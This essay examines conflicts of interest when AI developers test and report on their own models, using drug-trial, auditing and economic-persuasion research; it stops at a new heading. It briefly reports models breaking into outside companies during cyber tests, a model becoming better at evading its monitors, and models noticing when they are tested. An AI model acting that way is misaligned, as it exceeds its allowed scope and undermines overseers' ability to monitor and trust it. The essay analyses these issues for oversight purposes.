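# Conflicts of interest when an AI developer produces the safety evidence for its own products

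## The three roles and the conflict between them

The companies that build advanced AI models also produce most of the evidence about whether those models are safe. A developer, meaning a company that trains a model and sells access to it or otherwise deploys it, designs safety tests, runs them on its own model, publishes the results and decides whether to release the model. Good results improve its reputation, and it earns revenue from the release. The same company therefore tests the model, takes credit for the results and sells the product. This is a conflict of interest, and drug makers, credit rating agencies, accountants and aircraft manufacturers have worked under similar arrangements.

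### One model's path to release

OpenAI filled all three roles with GPT-6 Astra, which it released on September 3, 2026.

OpenAI tested Astra before releasing it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), posted on September 1, the company announced that the model had reached the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI wrote for itself to manage the most serious risks. A model at the Critical level can find unknown security flaws and turn them into attacks on many well-protected systems with nobody guiding each step. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It had also paused some training for two weeks after a July incident in which OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI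 models. In the same post, OpenAI judged the new protections good enough for release, and it launched Astra two days later.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra resisted misuse better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and kept more reliably within the limits of its tasks. Fast Company Middle East soon repeated OpenAI's description of Astra as the company's most intelligent and safest model to date, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026) carried a nearly identical line. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had become better at evading the systems that monitor it, and The Next Web put that admission in its headline.

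OpenAI then sold access to Astra, first to a limited set of organisations and, within days, to paying ChatGPT subscribers. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure usage. OpenAI earns no such fees from a model it holds back.

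Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, works in much the same way. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), one of its product heads said that Claude Fable 5 went through internal safety evaluations, internal attempts to break its protections, and attacks by outsiders before its release in June 2026. Anthropic reported on its evaluations in its own system card.

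### What safety evidence consists of

Safety evidence means the test results, risk assessments and arguments a developer offers to show that a model's risks are acceptable. There are roughly four kinds, and the Astra card has examples of each.

Capability tests measure what a model could do if someone misused it. OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, on which 36 human experts had averaged 22.1%. The company set its warning threshold at 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. Astra scored 55.78%, or 63.11% if its refusals count as correct answers. The second figure matters because a model may refuse dangerous questions it could have answered. Other capability tests are more realistic. OpenAI's security staff told Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it no hints. After 29 hours, it had a working attack on a version that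 lacked some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to break into the official release.

Behaviour tests look at what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to do harm. In one, OpenAI took very hard hacking exercises and planted an extra target in the testing equipment, which a model could reach only by attacking something outside its assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of attempts at its highest reasoning setting, while Astra never did. In another test, OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own employees' work and counted actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. It found 34 for Astra and 73 for Sol. These results are encouraging but have a known weakness. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be under test in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The gap between the models remained when OpenAI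 excluded those cases, but a model can suspect a test without writing that down.

Safeguard tests check whether a model's protections work. Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI acknowledged that some of that difference comes from how it built the test, because the attacking programs had generated the prompts to defeat earlier models.

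The fourth kind is the written risk assessment, which combines the test results into an argument that the remaining risk is tolerable. OpenAI wrote an internal Safeguards Report on Astra and published a summary in the card. Anthropic writes periodic risk reports, the latest in August 2026, and cites them in its system cards.

Outsiders can repeat only a small part of this work. Many of the tests use material that only the developer holds, such as employees' coding sessions or 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own research. Some need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which lacks the usual refusals and is not available to the public. OpenAI's internal attackers could read Astra's full reasoning and the company's safeguard policies, which no customer sees. The work also requires a lot of computing. One portion of the automated attacks on Astra's safeguards took about 200,000 hours on specialised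 chips.

Anyone can rerun a public benchmark, but it becomes less reliable as its questions and answers end up in training data. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into attacks, and OpenAI suspected that the model had partly remembered old flaws. So the company built a private version from flaws that became known after Astra's training data ended. The private test is better evidence, but nobody outside the company can check it.

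Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe what this leaves outsiders unable to establish: the exact conditions of a test, whether its conclusions carry over to real use, and whether the company softened or withheld bad results. They accept that developers have good reason to keep many details confidential. (Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models, so they too have a stake in the outside audits they propose.)

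### What a conflict of interest is

The standard definition comes from medicine, where researchers and doctors often take money from the companies whose drugs they study or prescribe. In the National Academies' *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a 2009 chapter, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine defined a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one. The committee drew on the work of Dennis Thompson of Harvard University. In *The Challenge of Conflict of Interest in Medicine* (2009), Thompson adds that the risk must be substantial and the belief in it reasonable, based on experience of similar cases. The idea is older than either text, and Rodwin points out in *Conflicts of Interest in Medicine* that it had long had a clear meaning in law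 and public policy.

The primary interest is whatever the judgement is supposed to serve, such as the welfare of patients or the integrity of research. Secondary interests include money, professional advancement and recognition. Most of them are legitimate, and they become objectionable only when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision. Rules concentrate on money because it is easier to count, but neither Thompson nor the committee thinks money is more corrupting than the other interests.

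For an AI developer, the primary interest is public safety, and in particular an accurate account of a model's risks. Revenue is one secondary interest. Another is the credit for a good system card, which the developer would still earn if it gave the model away.

I think most readers of Thompson would agree that whether a company has a conflict of interest depends on what it claims to be doing. Nobody calls ordinary salesmanship a conflict of interest, because a company, unlike a doctor, owes its shareholders a return.

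A firm that only sold software would owe buyers little beyond an honest description of the product. OpenAI also made a judgement about public safety when it declared that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", and that judgement affects people who will never buy the product.

Thompson argues that conflicts of interest vary in severity. Undue influence becomes more likely as the secondary interest grows, as the tie becomes longer and closer, and as the person judging has more discretion. The possible harm grows with the value of what is at stake and the number of people affected, and shrinks if independent reviewers can overrule the decision. By these criteria, an AI developer's conflict looks severe. The model under test is the company's main product, the testers are its employees, and the methods are new enough to leave much to the testers' judgement. Thompson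 also allows that a conflict can be worth accepting. For example, a scientist who discovered a treatment and holds the patent may have to help design the trial, because nobody else knows enough to make it valid. Developers can make a similar argument for testing their own models.

### Conflict without misconduct

A conflict of interest is a property of a situation. It exists whether or not anyone gives way to it, so pointing one out is not an accusation. The National Academies committee noted that physicians and researchers sometimes take offence anyway, and that people accused of a conflict often reply that they would never let money sway them. That may be true, but outsiders cannot observe motives, a serious inquiry into them would be intrusive, and people do not always know their own.

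A second reply is that only the results should be judged. Thompson answers that the people affected often cannot assess the results, and that experts may be able to do so only after the damage is done. This answer is stronger in AI because outsiders can reproduce so little of the evidence. OpenAI's delay of Astra and its publication of unwelcome findings count in its favour, but they cannot settle the matter because a reader of the card does not know what else the company found.

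A conflict of interest is different from bias, fraud and capture. Bias is an actual skew in the evidence or the decision, and it can result from many small choices without anyone intending it. Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing a result. Capture happens when a body meant to check a company comes to serve that company's interests. A developer's internal test team can be biased, but capture is a danger for the regulators and outside evaluators who oversee the developer.

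Independence also has two senses. An assessor is independent in fact if nothing unduly influences its judgement, and independent in appearance if it has no ties that would make a reasonable outsider doubt its independence. An employee who tests her employer's model may be independent in fact, but her job is a tie that prevents her from being independent in appearance.

Independence in appearance is more than a matter of public relations. Thompson objects to rules that contrast "actual" with "apparent" conflicts because the contrast suggests that no real conflict exists until somebody's judgement has gone wrong. He also objects that it invites accusations from people who know nothing of the facts. His test is what reasonable people would conclude from the relevant public facts, and the outsider in the definition of independence in appearance should meet the same standard.

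### Four questions

To locate a conflict of interest in any system of testing, it helps to ask who chooses the tests, who pays for them, who controls publication, and who decides on release. Four different parties can do these things, but a typical AI developer does most of them itself.

The developer chooses most of the tests, and often the pass marks. Before Astra's release, OpenAI replaced two of its three tests of advanced biological design with three new ones. It had been working towards this change before it began testing the model. It set the warning lines for the new tests after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and called them preliminary. Astra did not cross the warning line on any of the three tests. Outside evaluators also ran some tests that they chose themselves.

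The developer also pays for its internal tests, including the salaries of the staff who run them and the computing they use. Payment is a concern even when outsiders do the work, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent study of ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

The developer also largely controls what is published. OpenAI decided which parts of its Safeguards Report to summarise for the public, and withheld details that might help attackers. After the launch it revised the card several times, once to correct health scores distorted by a faulty test set-up, and it logged the changes. Brundage and colleagues write that developers can also substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on non-public information.

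Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, argue that the public knows of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. They are campaigning for a bill that would license independent verifiers, and they overstate the point in the OpenAI case because, by their own account, Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity. Their argument is better supported by the Anthropic case, in which the company's models broke into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Nobody detected the break-ins at the time, and Anthropic discovered them months later by reviewing its own records.

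The developer's leaders make the release decision. At OpenAI, they do so after a Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation based on the internal report. New laws in California and the European Union impose some duties on developers, and OpenAI (2026) published a framework in May explaining how its practices fit them. It added that the foundation remains the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI itself wrote and applies.

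## How an interested party can tilt evidence without lying

A developer can publish only true statements and still give the public too favourable a picture of its model. Safety testing requires many judgement calls, most with more than one defensible answer, and a company with money at stake can keep picking the answer that suits it. Its staff may do this deliberately, but psychologists who study conflicts of interest think people more often do it without noticing.

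### Where the discretion lies

The developer first chooses which risks to test, and it gets no bad results on the risks it leaves out. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the model, theft of the model or of user data, and social effects such as addiction to AI. A company that reports excellent results on misuse and model behaviour can seem safe overall without showing that it has addressed the other two. It can also test the model thoroughly but neglect everything around it, including its internal use of unreleased models.

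A developer also chooses how much effort to put into elicitation, or drawing out a model's full abilities in a test. Weak effort makes a model look less dangerous. Suppose a model succeeds at some harmful task in 2% of attempts. Ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, while 200 attempts will all fail less than 2% of the time. If every attempt fails, the developer can truthfully write "the model did not succeed" after either test. The length of each attempt matters too. GPT-6 Astra's browser attack first succeeded after about 29 hours, so a tester who stopped it after a day would have recorded a failure.

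Someone also has to decide what score counts as worrying. On the virology questions, the average expert's score of 22.1% would have been as reasonable a warning threshold as OpenAI's 31%. A model scoring 27% would trigger a warning under the lower threshold but not the higher one. Astra scored far above both, so the choice made no difference in that case.

Testers also decide when to stop checking a result. When a result is alarming, good testers look for a fault in the set-up. If they don't look as hard after a reassuring result, they will fix the errors that made the model seem dangerous and leave in the ones that made it seem safe.

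The developer's last two choices, made after testing, are which results to report and how to word the conclusion. A developer could write "We found no evidence that the model can do this" after searching for a year or for an afternoon. OpenAI's claim that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk depends on what counts as sufficient, which OpenAI also decided.

### Reporting the best of five tests

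A small calculation shows how much damage selective reporting can do. Take a model that is safe with probability 0.7 before anyone tests it. A safe model passes the test 90% of the time, and an unsafe one passes 20% of the time. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that a model is safe once it has passed:

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 0.63 / 0.69 ≈ 0.91

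Now suppose the developer runs five independent tests of this kind and reports only the best result. A safe model will almost certainly pass at least one of them. An unsafe model fails all five with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so it passes at least one with probability 0.67. A reported pass is then much weaker evidence:

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.67) ≈ 0.78

The pass is genuine, but for a reader who knows it was picked from five tests, it raises the probability of safety only from 0.70 to 0.78. A reader who doesn't know about the other four tests will put it at 0.91. If those four were all failures, anyone who saw the full set would put it below 0.01.

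A developer that tests until the first pass, and gives up after five failures, can get the same numbers as it would through selective reporting. Choosing among outside assessors can have a similar effect, and bond issuers have long been able to choose among rating agencies. In medicine, favourable trials are published more often than unfavourable ones, a tendency called publication bias.

The example probably overstates the effect for AI, because tests of the same model tend to miss the same problems and so are not fully independent. If the five tests always agreed, picking the best result would change nothing. Still, a reader cannot correct for this selection without knowing how many tests the developer ran.

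### Persuading an audience that knows the rules

Selective reporting works on readers who are unaware of it. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* that an interested party can also gain by choosing the test, even when the audience knows exactly how the test works and the law requires the party to report the result honestly.

"Bayesian Persuasion" (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge. Both believe there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Without an investigation, the judge always acquits. A perfect investigation would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor gets more convictions from an imperfect investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. After an incriminating result, the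 judge puts the chance of guilt at exactly 50% and convicts. She therefore convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

The investigation does not make the judge's verdicts more accurate. She is right 70% of the time, the same as if she acquitted everyone without an investigation.

The same reasoning works for the model with a 0.7 chance of being safe. Suppose the audience, perhaps a regulator or a large customer, will accept the model only if the probability of safety is at least 0.9. With no test, it refuses. With a perfect test, it accepts 70% of the time. The developer can instead design a test that every safe model passes, along with some share *q* of unsafe ones, and raise *q* until a pass leaves the audience at exactly 0.9:

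0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3*q*) = 0.9, so *q* ≈ 0.26

Out of 100 such models, all 70 safe ones pass, and so do about 8 of the 30 unsafe ones, so the audience accepts about 78. Nobody has deceived the audience, which correctly believes that a model that passes has a 90% chance of being safe. But the developer could have built a test that failed more of the unsafe models, and it had no reason to.

An audience can protect itself by demanding stronger evidence. If it accepts a model only when it is at least 99% sure the model is safe, the developer has to cut the share of unsafe models that pass its test to about 2%. If 70% is enough for the audience, the developer has no reason to run an informative test.

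Kamenica and Gentzkow's model only partly fits real developers. It assumes that the sender and the audience start with the same information, that the audience sees the design of the test, and that the sender cannot hide or distort the result. In practice, a developer usually knows a good deal about its AI model before formal testing starts, and outsiders seldom know the exact test conditions. Nobody can tune a test to let through exactly 26% of unsafe models, either. Even so, as in the model, a rule requiring honest reports does not remove the advantage of designing the test.

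### Why silence might force disclosure

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately proposed a far more optimistic theory. They argued that a seller with verifiable information about its product will end up revealing all of it, because buyers will treat silence as bad news.

Five hypothetical developers have models with safety scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and each can prove its own score. If all of them stay silent, buyers assume the average, which is 3. The developers with 4 and 5 therefore gain by disclosing their scores. Buyers then know that the silent ones average 2, so the developer with 3 discloses too. The remaining average falls to 1.5, and the developer with 2 follows. Only the developer with 1 is left, and buyers can infer its score from its silence. Economists call this unravelling. If it worked for AI, there would be little need to force developers to publish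 anything.

The argument holds only if the seller has the information, buyers know that it does, and buyers can verify what it discloses. Disclosure must also place little burden on the seller, and buyers must assume the worst if it stays silent.

Most of these conditions fail at least partly for AI developers. Outsiders often don't know which tests a developer ran, so silence about a risk may mean a bad result or no test. That ambiguity also gives developers a reason not to look for risks. Outsiders can verify only a small part of what developers publish. Testing is also expensive, and *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2009) leaves open whether sellers who bear such costs will test too little or too much. Developers sometimes have a good reason to withhold details of a weakness, since those details can help attackers. A reader who assumed the worst about every gap in a system card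 would therefore often be wrong.

Readers don't seem to assume the worst when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which people played a simple game where senders could reveal or withhold private information. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. The senders' guesses about the receivers were accurate on average, and they took advantage of this trust. The public gets little such feedback about AI, because serious accidents are rare and a model may be obsolete before anyone learns whether its safety evidence was sound.

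The theory probably holds for well-known public benchmarks, where readers expect a score and notice when it is missing. It is much weaker for the private tests that matter most for severe risks.

### What an interest does to judgement

The developer described so far could be tilting the evidence deliberately. In the 1990s, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and several colleagues ran experiments on lawsuits that suggest an interested party can also do it without intending to.

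Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff, who was suing for $100,000, and the other played the defendant. Each was offered a reward for coming close to predicting what a real judge had awarded on the same material. The judge had awarded $30,560. Plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

In one version of the bargaining experiment, half of the participants learned their role before reading the file and half learned it afterwards (Autor 2006, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*). Pairs who knew their roles from the start settled less often. The order shouldn't have mattered much if people were merely shading their estimates to suit their side. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein 1997) concludes that the bias comes from evaluating the information selectively. Like the participants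 who learned their role first, an employee who tests her employer's model knows her side before she sees any results.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. It was so small that one of their statistical analyses favoured no effect. They still judged the replication a success, partly because the way participants weighed the legal arguments fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

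Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, then tested a way to reduce self-serving bias. They gave the case to 49 pairs of business students and asked about half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. In the other pairs, plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by $21,783 on average, and 35% of pairs failed to settle. In the pairs that listed weaknesses, the gap was $4,676 and only 4% failed to settle. The researchers concede that their instructions may have hinted at the result they wanted. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had not reduced it; they expected to see it in their opponents and thought themselves immune.

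Conflicts of interest can sway professionals too. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five cases in which accounting rules offered no clear answer. They told half of the auditors that the company had hired them, and the other half that they worked for an outside investor. The first group approved the company's accounts 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the conflict of interest was only a line in a hypothetical case. The auditors also had reason to be careful, since they had recently come from Arthur Andersen, the firm that collapsed after auditing Enron, and their consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias".

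Researchers ran two further experiments to find the cause. In the first, 112 people worked in groups of four, playing the buyer and seller of a fictional company and an agent for each. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the experimenters an estimate of the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of a figure set by experts, which was $14 million. Sellers' agents put the value at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $0.13 million, but those estimates averaged $4.2 million below the experts' figure.

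These private estimates were biased whether agents received a fixed fee or earned more when their client succeeded, and the form of pay made no significant difference. In the last experiment every agent received a fixed fee, and the bias persisted even among those who never met their clients, so taking on the role was apparently enough to cause it. If that carries over to AI companies, paying safety staff a flat salary with no shares would not make them neutral. The experiments can't show that money is harmless, though, because the sums were a few dollars and an AI researcher's shares may be worth millions.

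### Moral seduction

Small biases of this kind can accumulate. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) call this process "moral seduction" in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*. Professionals come under gradual pressure to slant their conclusions, and most never notice how much their conclusions have shifted.

Small concessions can lead to a cover-up, as in an example of an auditor and a client over four years. In the first year, the auditor accepts an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly past the edge, and the auditor ignores it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. By the third year, the auditor is approving a clear violation and hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. In the fourth, the two are hiding what they have done. At each step, speaking up would bring a certain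 and immediate loss, while staying quiet brings only a chance of disgrace later.

People scrutinise evidence more closely when it is unwelcome. They are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, which is a concern wherever a committee reviews a conclusion that others have drafted. Their judgments also shift towards the known views of the people they answer to. Moore and colleagues think reviewers reason more carefully when they answer to respected experts whose opinions are hard to guess. Such reviewers also need enough power to enforce their conclusions. On Enron, Arthur Andersen's leaders overruled the internal group responsible for upholding the firm's standards.

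If the bias is unconscious, the usual search for culprits seems misguided. When US regulators held hearings on auditors' consulting work in 2000, they looked for an email or memo that would prove deliberate corruption. Unconscious bias would not produce one, either at an audit firm or at an AI developer whose staff sincerely believed every line of a system card.

The four-year story is a hypothesis, however, supported largely by laboratory psychology. According to the article, evidence on whether fear of dismissal lowers the quality of real audits is indirect, and studies of consulting fees have conflicting results. An AI developer could take similar steps, since each release sets a precedent for the next and a new model is often only a little more capable than the last. The psychology can't show whether developers have actually slid in this way.

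### When disclosure backfires

The standard response to a conflict of interest is to disclose it, on the theory that a warned audience will discount what it hears. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah find in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually every policy on conflicts of interest includes disclosure.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested this with jars of coins worth $18.16 on average. The 147 participants were students, who acted as either estimators or advisers. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. Advisers examined the jars closely and suggested values to the estimators. Cain's dissertation of the same name gives the full results.

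Advisers who earned more when estimators guessed accurately suggested $16.48 on average. Advisers who earned more when estimators guessed high suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive, and $24.16 if a prominent note disclosed it. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not enough to offset the higher advice. The advice rose by $4, while the gap between the advice and the estimators' guesses grew by less than $2.50. The estimators' average error rose from $5.14 to $6.69.

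Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. One is strategic exaggeration, in which advisers inflate their advice because they expect the audience to discount it. The other is moral licensing, in which advisers feel it is fair to mislead an audience that has been warned. Audiences also find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it. In another experiment, Cain and Moore suggested a figure for the population of the United States that was far too high or far too low, then asked students for their own answers. The answers shifted towards the suggested figure even when a note warned that the figure's source wanted to mislead.

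The coin experiment was flawed because people tended to undervalue the jars, so inflated advice was sometimes closer to the truth. A second study used house prices, gave the estimators much better information, and paired each estimator with the same adviser for four rounds. Advisers with a conflict of interest still suggested higher prices when they had to disclose it, an average of $255,394 compared with $236,137 when they did not, for houses that had sold for about $190,000.

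Other researchers have found in experiments that disclosure reduced bias because advisers had reputations to protect, audiences could punish bad advice, or advisers followed a professional norm of putting clients first. Cain and Banker (2020) review these experiments in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* and argue that they made lying unrealistically easy to spot. In one, advisers knew the narrow range in which the true value lay, many gave figures outside it, and the audience found out afterwards. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the distinction is useful. Disclosure seems to help more when an audience can catch a false statement than when the adviser could plausibly have believed the advice.

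Most safety evidence for AI depends on choices that are hard to prove wrong, such as a generous threshold or a short test, and the people who made them may well have thought them reasonable. Developers do have reputations at stake and face expert readers, unlike the students with the coin jars. Every reader of a system card already knows who wrote it, so disclosing the conflict would add almost nothing. Readers would learn more from how many tests the developer ran, how much effort it put into them, and when it set the pass mark.

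## Drug trials: what happens when the seller runs the test

Drug makers have tested their own products for decades, long enough for researchers to measure how this affects the evidence. Companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, according to *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024), and a late-stage trial costs $35 million on average. The manufacturer usually chooses and pays for the test, often analyses the data, and has a large say in what reaches the medical journals. A state regulator, however, decides whether the drug goes on sale.

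### Who does what

Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, describe how the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviews drug trials. A company must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use to support an application. It files a protocol that sets out in advance how it will collect and analyse the data and specifies the primary outcome, the measurement that determines whether the trial succeeds. After the trial, the company reports the results by the planned method and gives the raw data to the FDA, whose statisticians run their own analyses.

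Doctors mostly read journals, and for a long time no comparable rules governed what companies published there. A company could report eight trials to the FDA and publish the best four. Researchers can therefore compare the account of its trials that a company had to give the FDA with the one it chose to publish.

### Do sponsored trials favour the sponsor?

The largest summary of the evidence is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical research. Andreas Lundh and four co-authors pooled findings from 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials covered by those papers at more than 8,000.

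Sponsored studies were more likely than independent ones to find that the product worked, with a risk ratio of 1.27 (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50 in every 100 independent studies favoured a product, about 64 in every 100 sponsored ones would. For favourable overall conclusions, the ratio was 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51). The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often. The review's findings on harms were inconclusive, because only four papers made the comparison and the confidence interval ran from 0.64 to 2.93.

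In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, spoke of "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's grades, which were moderate quality for the efficacy results and low for the conclusions. The pattern is also not universal. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counts eleven studies of the question in surgery, of which five found a link and six did not.

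Company-funded trials may also favor the company's drug because companies put their money into drugs that work. To account for this, Oostrom compared trials of exactly the same pair of drugs with different funders. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of 14 trials against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor came out ahead in 12 of them. It came out ahead in only one of three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its own manufacturer was involved. Oostrom found that companies do test better drugs and pick weaker competitors, but neither can explain a gap between trials of the same pair.

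### Why good methods do not prevent it

The Cochrane reviewers found that sponsored studies did no worse on most standard quality checks, such as whether researchers assigned patients to treatments at random. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, which keeps patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. These checks show whether a trial answered its question properly, but they are much less useful for judging whether the question was fair.

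The choice of comparator is the simplest example. Most industry-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the company's drug with a placebo, another of its own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Even a flawless trial of this kind doesn't show whether a rival's drug is better. The choice of dose can also favor the company's drug, because a rival's drug looks weak if the dose is too low and causes more side effects if it is too high.

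The choice of patients can also affect a trial's result. Pfizer, which sold the antidepressant Zoloft, ran a trial of the herbal remedy St John's wort and concluded that it did not work for major depression. Critics replied that the patients were seriously depressed, and even the herb's strongest advocates recommended it only for milder cases.

After a trial ends, the seller can still choose which outcomes to report and how to word the results. Two trials of the antidepressant desvenlafaxine each failed on their primary outcome. They were published only in a single article that pooled them, used a different method to handle dropouts and reported a significant benefit. The individual failures appeared on the fifth page of the results.

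Oostrom tried to estimate how much each mechanism contributes. Differences in dose, length, patient age and other recorded design features explained almost none of the sponsorship effect, though the estimate is imprecise and many features go unrecorded. Unpublished trials explained between about half and about 90% of the effect, depending on how many trials are missing. These calculations are rough and rest on strong assumptions, but they help explain Cochrane's puzzle, because checking the quality of published trials can't reveal the missing ones.

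### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, and searched the journals for each trial to measure how far the published accounts differed from the FDA's.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in line with the FDA's view | Published as positive, against the FDA's view | Not published |
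|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 94% of trials, while the FDA saw them in 51%. Eleven articles conflicted with the FDA's view. Their planned primary outcomes had shown no significant benefit, so they led with other outcomes that had. Nine of the 11 omitted the primary outcome.

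The drugs had an effect, but the published record made it look about a third larger than it was. The average benefit over placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA data. This is the selective reporting described in the previous section, in trials involving thousands of patients.

Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the bad results or journals had rejected them. The distinction matters more for assigning blame than for patients. Without the FDA's files, even careful readers would have found little sign of the problem. It also extends beyond antidepressants, and *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples from 40 medical conditions.

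### Vioxx

Unlike the antidepressant study, the history of rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx, concerns whether a drug was killing people. More than 80 million patients took it between 1999 and 2004, when Merck withdrew it because of the danger to the heart. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* reports that one trial found 16 extra heart attacks or strokes per 1,000 patients with no history of heart disease.

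Merck had also tested rofecoxib against Alzheimer's disease. Psaty and Kronmal (2008), in *Reporting Mortality Findings in Trials of Rofecoxib for Alzheimer Disease*, used documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what the company knew about deaths in two of those trials. (Kronmal had first seen the documents while working for a lawyer who was suing over the drug.)

In April 2001, a Merck statistician combined the two trials. Of 1,069 patients assigned to rofecoxib, 34 had died, compared with 12 of 1,078 on placebo. Adjusted for age and sex, the death rate was about three times as high on rofecoxib. In July, Merck gave the FDA different counts, 29 deaths on rofecoxib and 17 on placebo, and concluded that they did not indicate a specific increased risk.

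Both sets of numbers came from the same patients. The April analysis counted deaths among everyone assigned to each treatment, including people who had stopped taking it. The July figures apparently left out deaths in the larger trial that occurred more than 14 days after a patient stopped treatment. Researchers use both methods, but the trials' own plan for safety data specified the first.

The FDA noticed the extra deaths in one trial anyway. In December it asked whether the safety board for the other trial, which was still running, knew about them. Merck replied that there was no such board and that the differences were probably due to chance. The trial went on for about two more years. Merck sent the FDA the fuller mortality data in 2003. The journal articles of 2004 and 2005 listed deaths without a statistical test and described the drug as well tolerated.

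Merck disputes this account. Its lawyer said the company had rebutted the allegations in court and had later given the FDA the revised data, according to KFF Health News' *Many Vioxx Studies Were Written by Merck Employees, Paid Consultants*. An earlier dispute concerned a trial in arthritis patients. The published article reported 17 heart attacks among patients on rofecoxib, when there had been 20. Merck said the other three occurred after a preset cut-off date. Including them would have raised the relative risk from 4.25 to 5.0, according to the Canadian medical journal CMAJ, so the published figures already gave careful readers cause for alarm.

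According to the US Justice Department, Merck pleaded guilty in 2011 to a marketing offence involving Vioxx and paid a criminal fine of about $322 million. It also agreed to pay $628 million to settle civil allegations, including that it made false statements about the drug's safety for the heart. The settlement did not establish whether the allegations were true.

The regulator had expert staff, legal power and a suspicion that turned out to be right, but it still depended on Merck to disclose what the company's own analysis had found.

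### Registration, and whether it works

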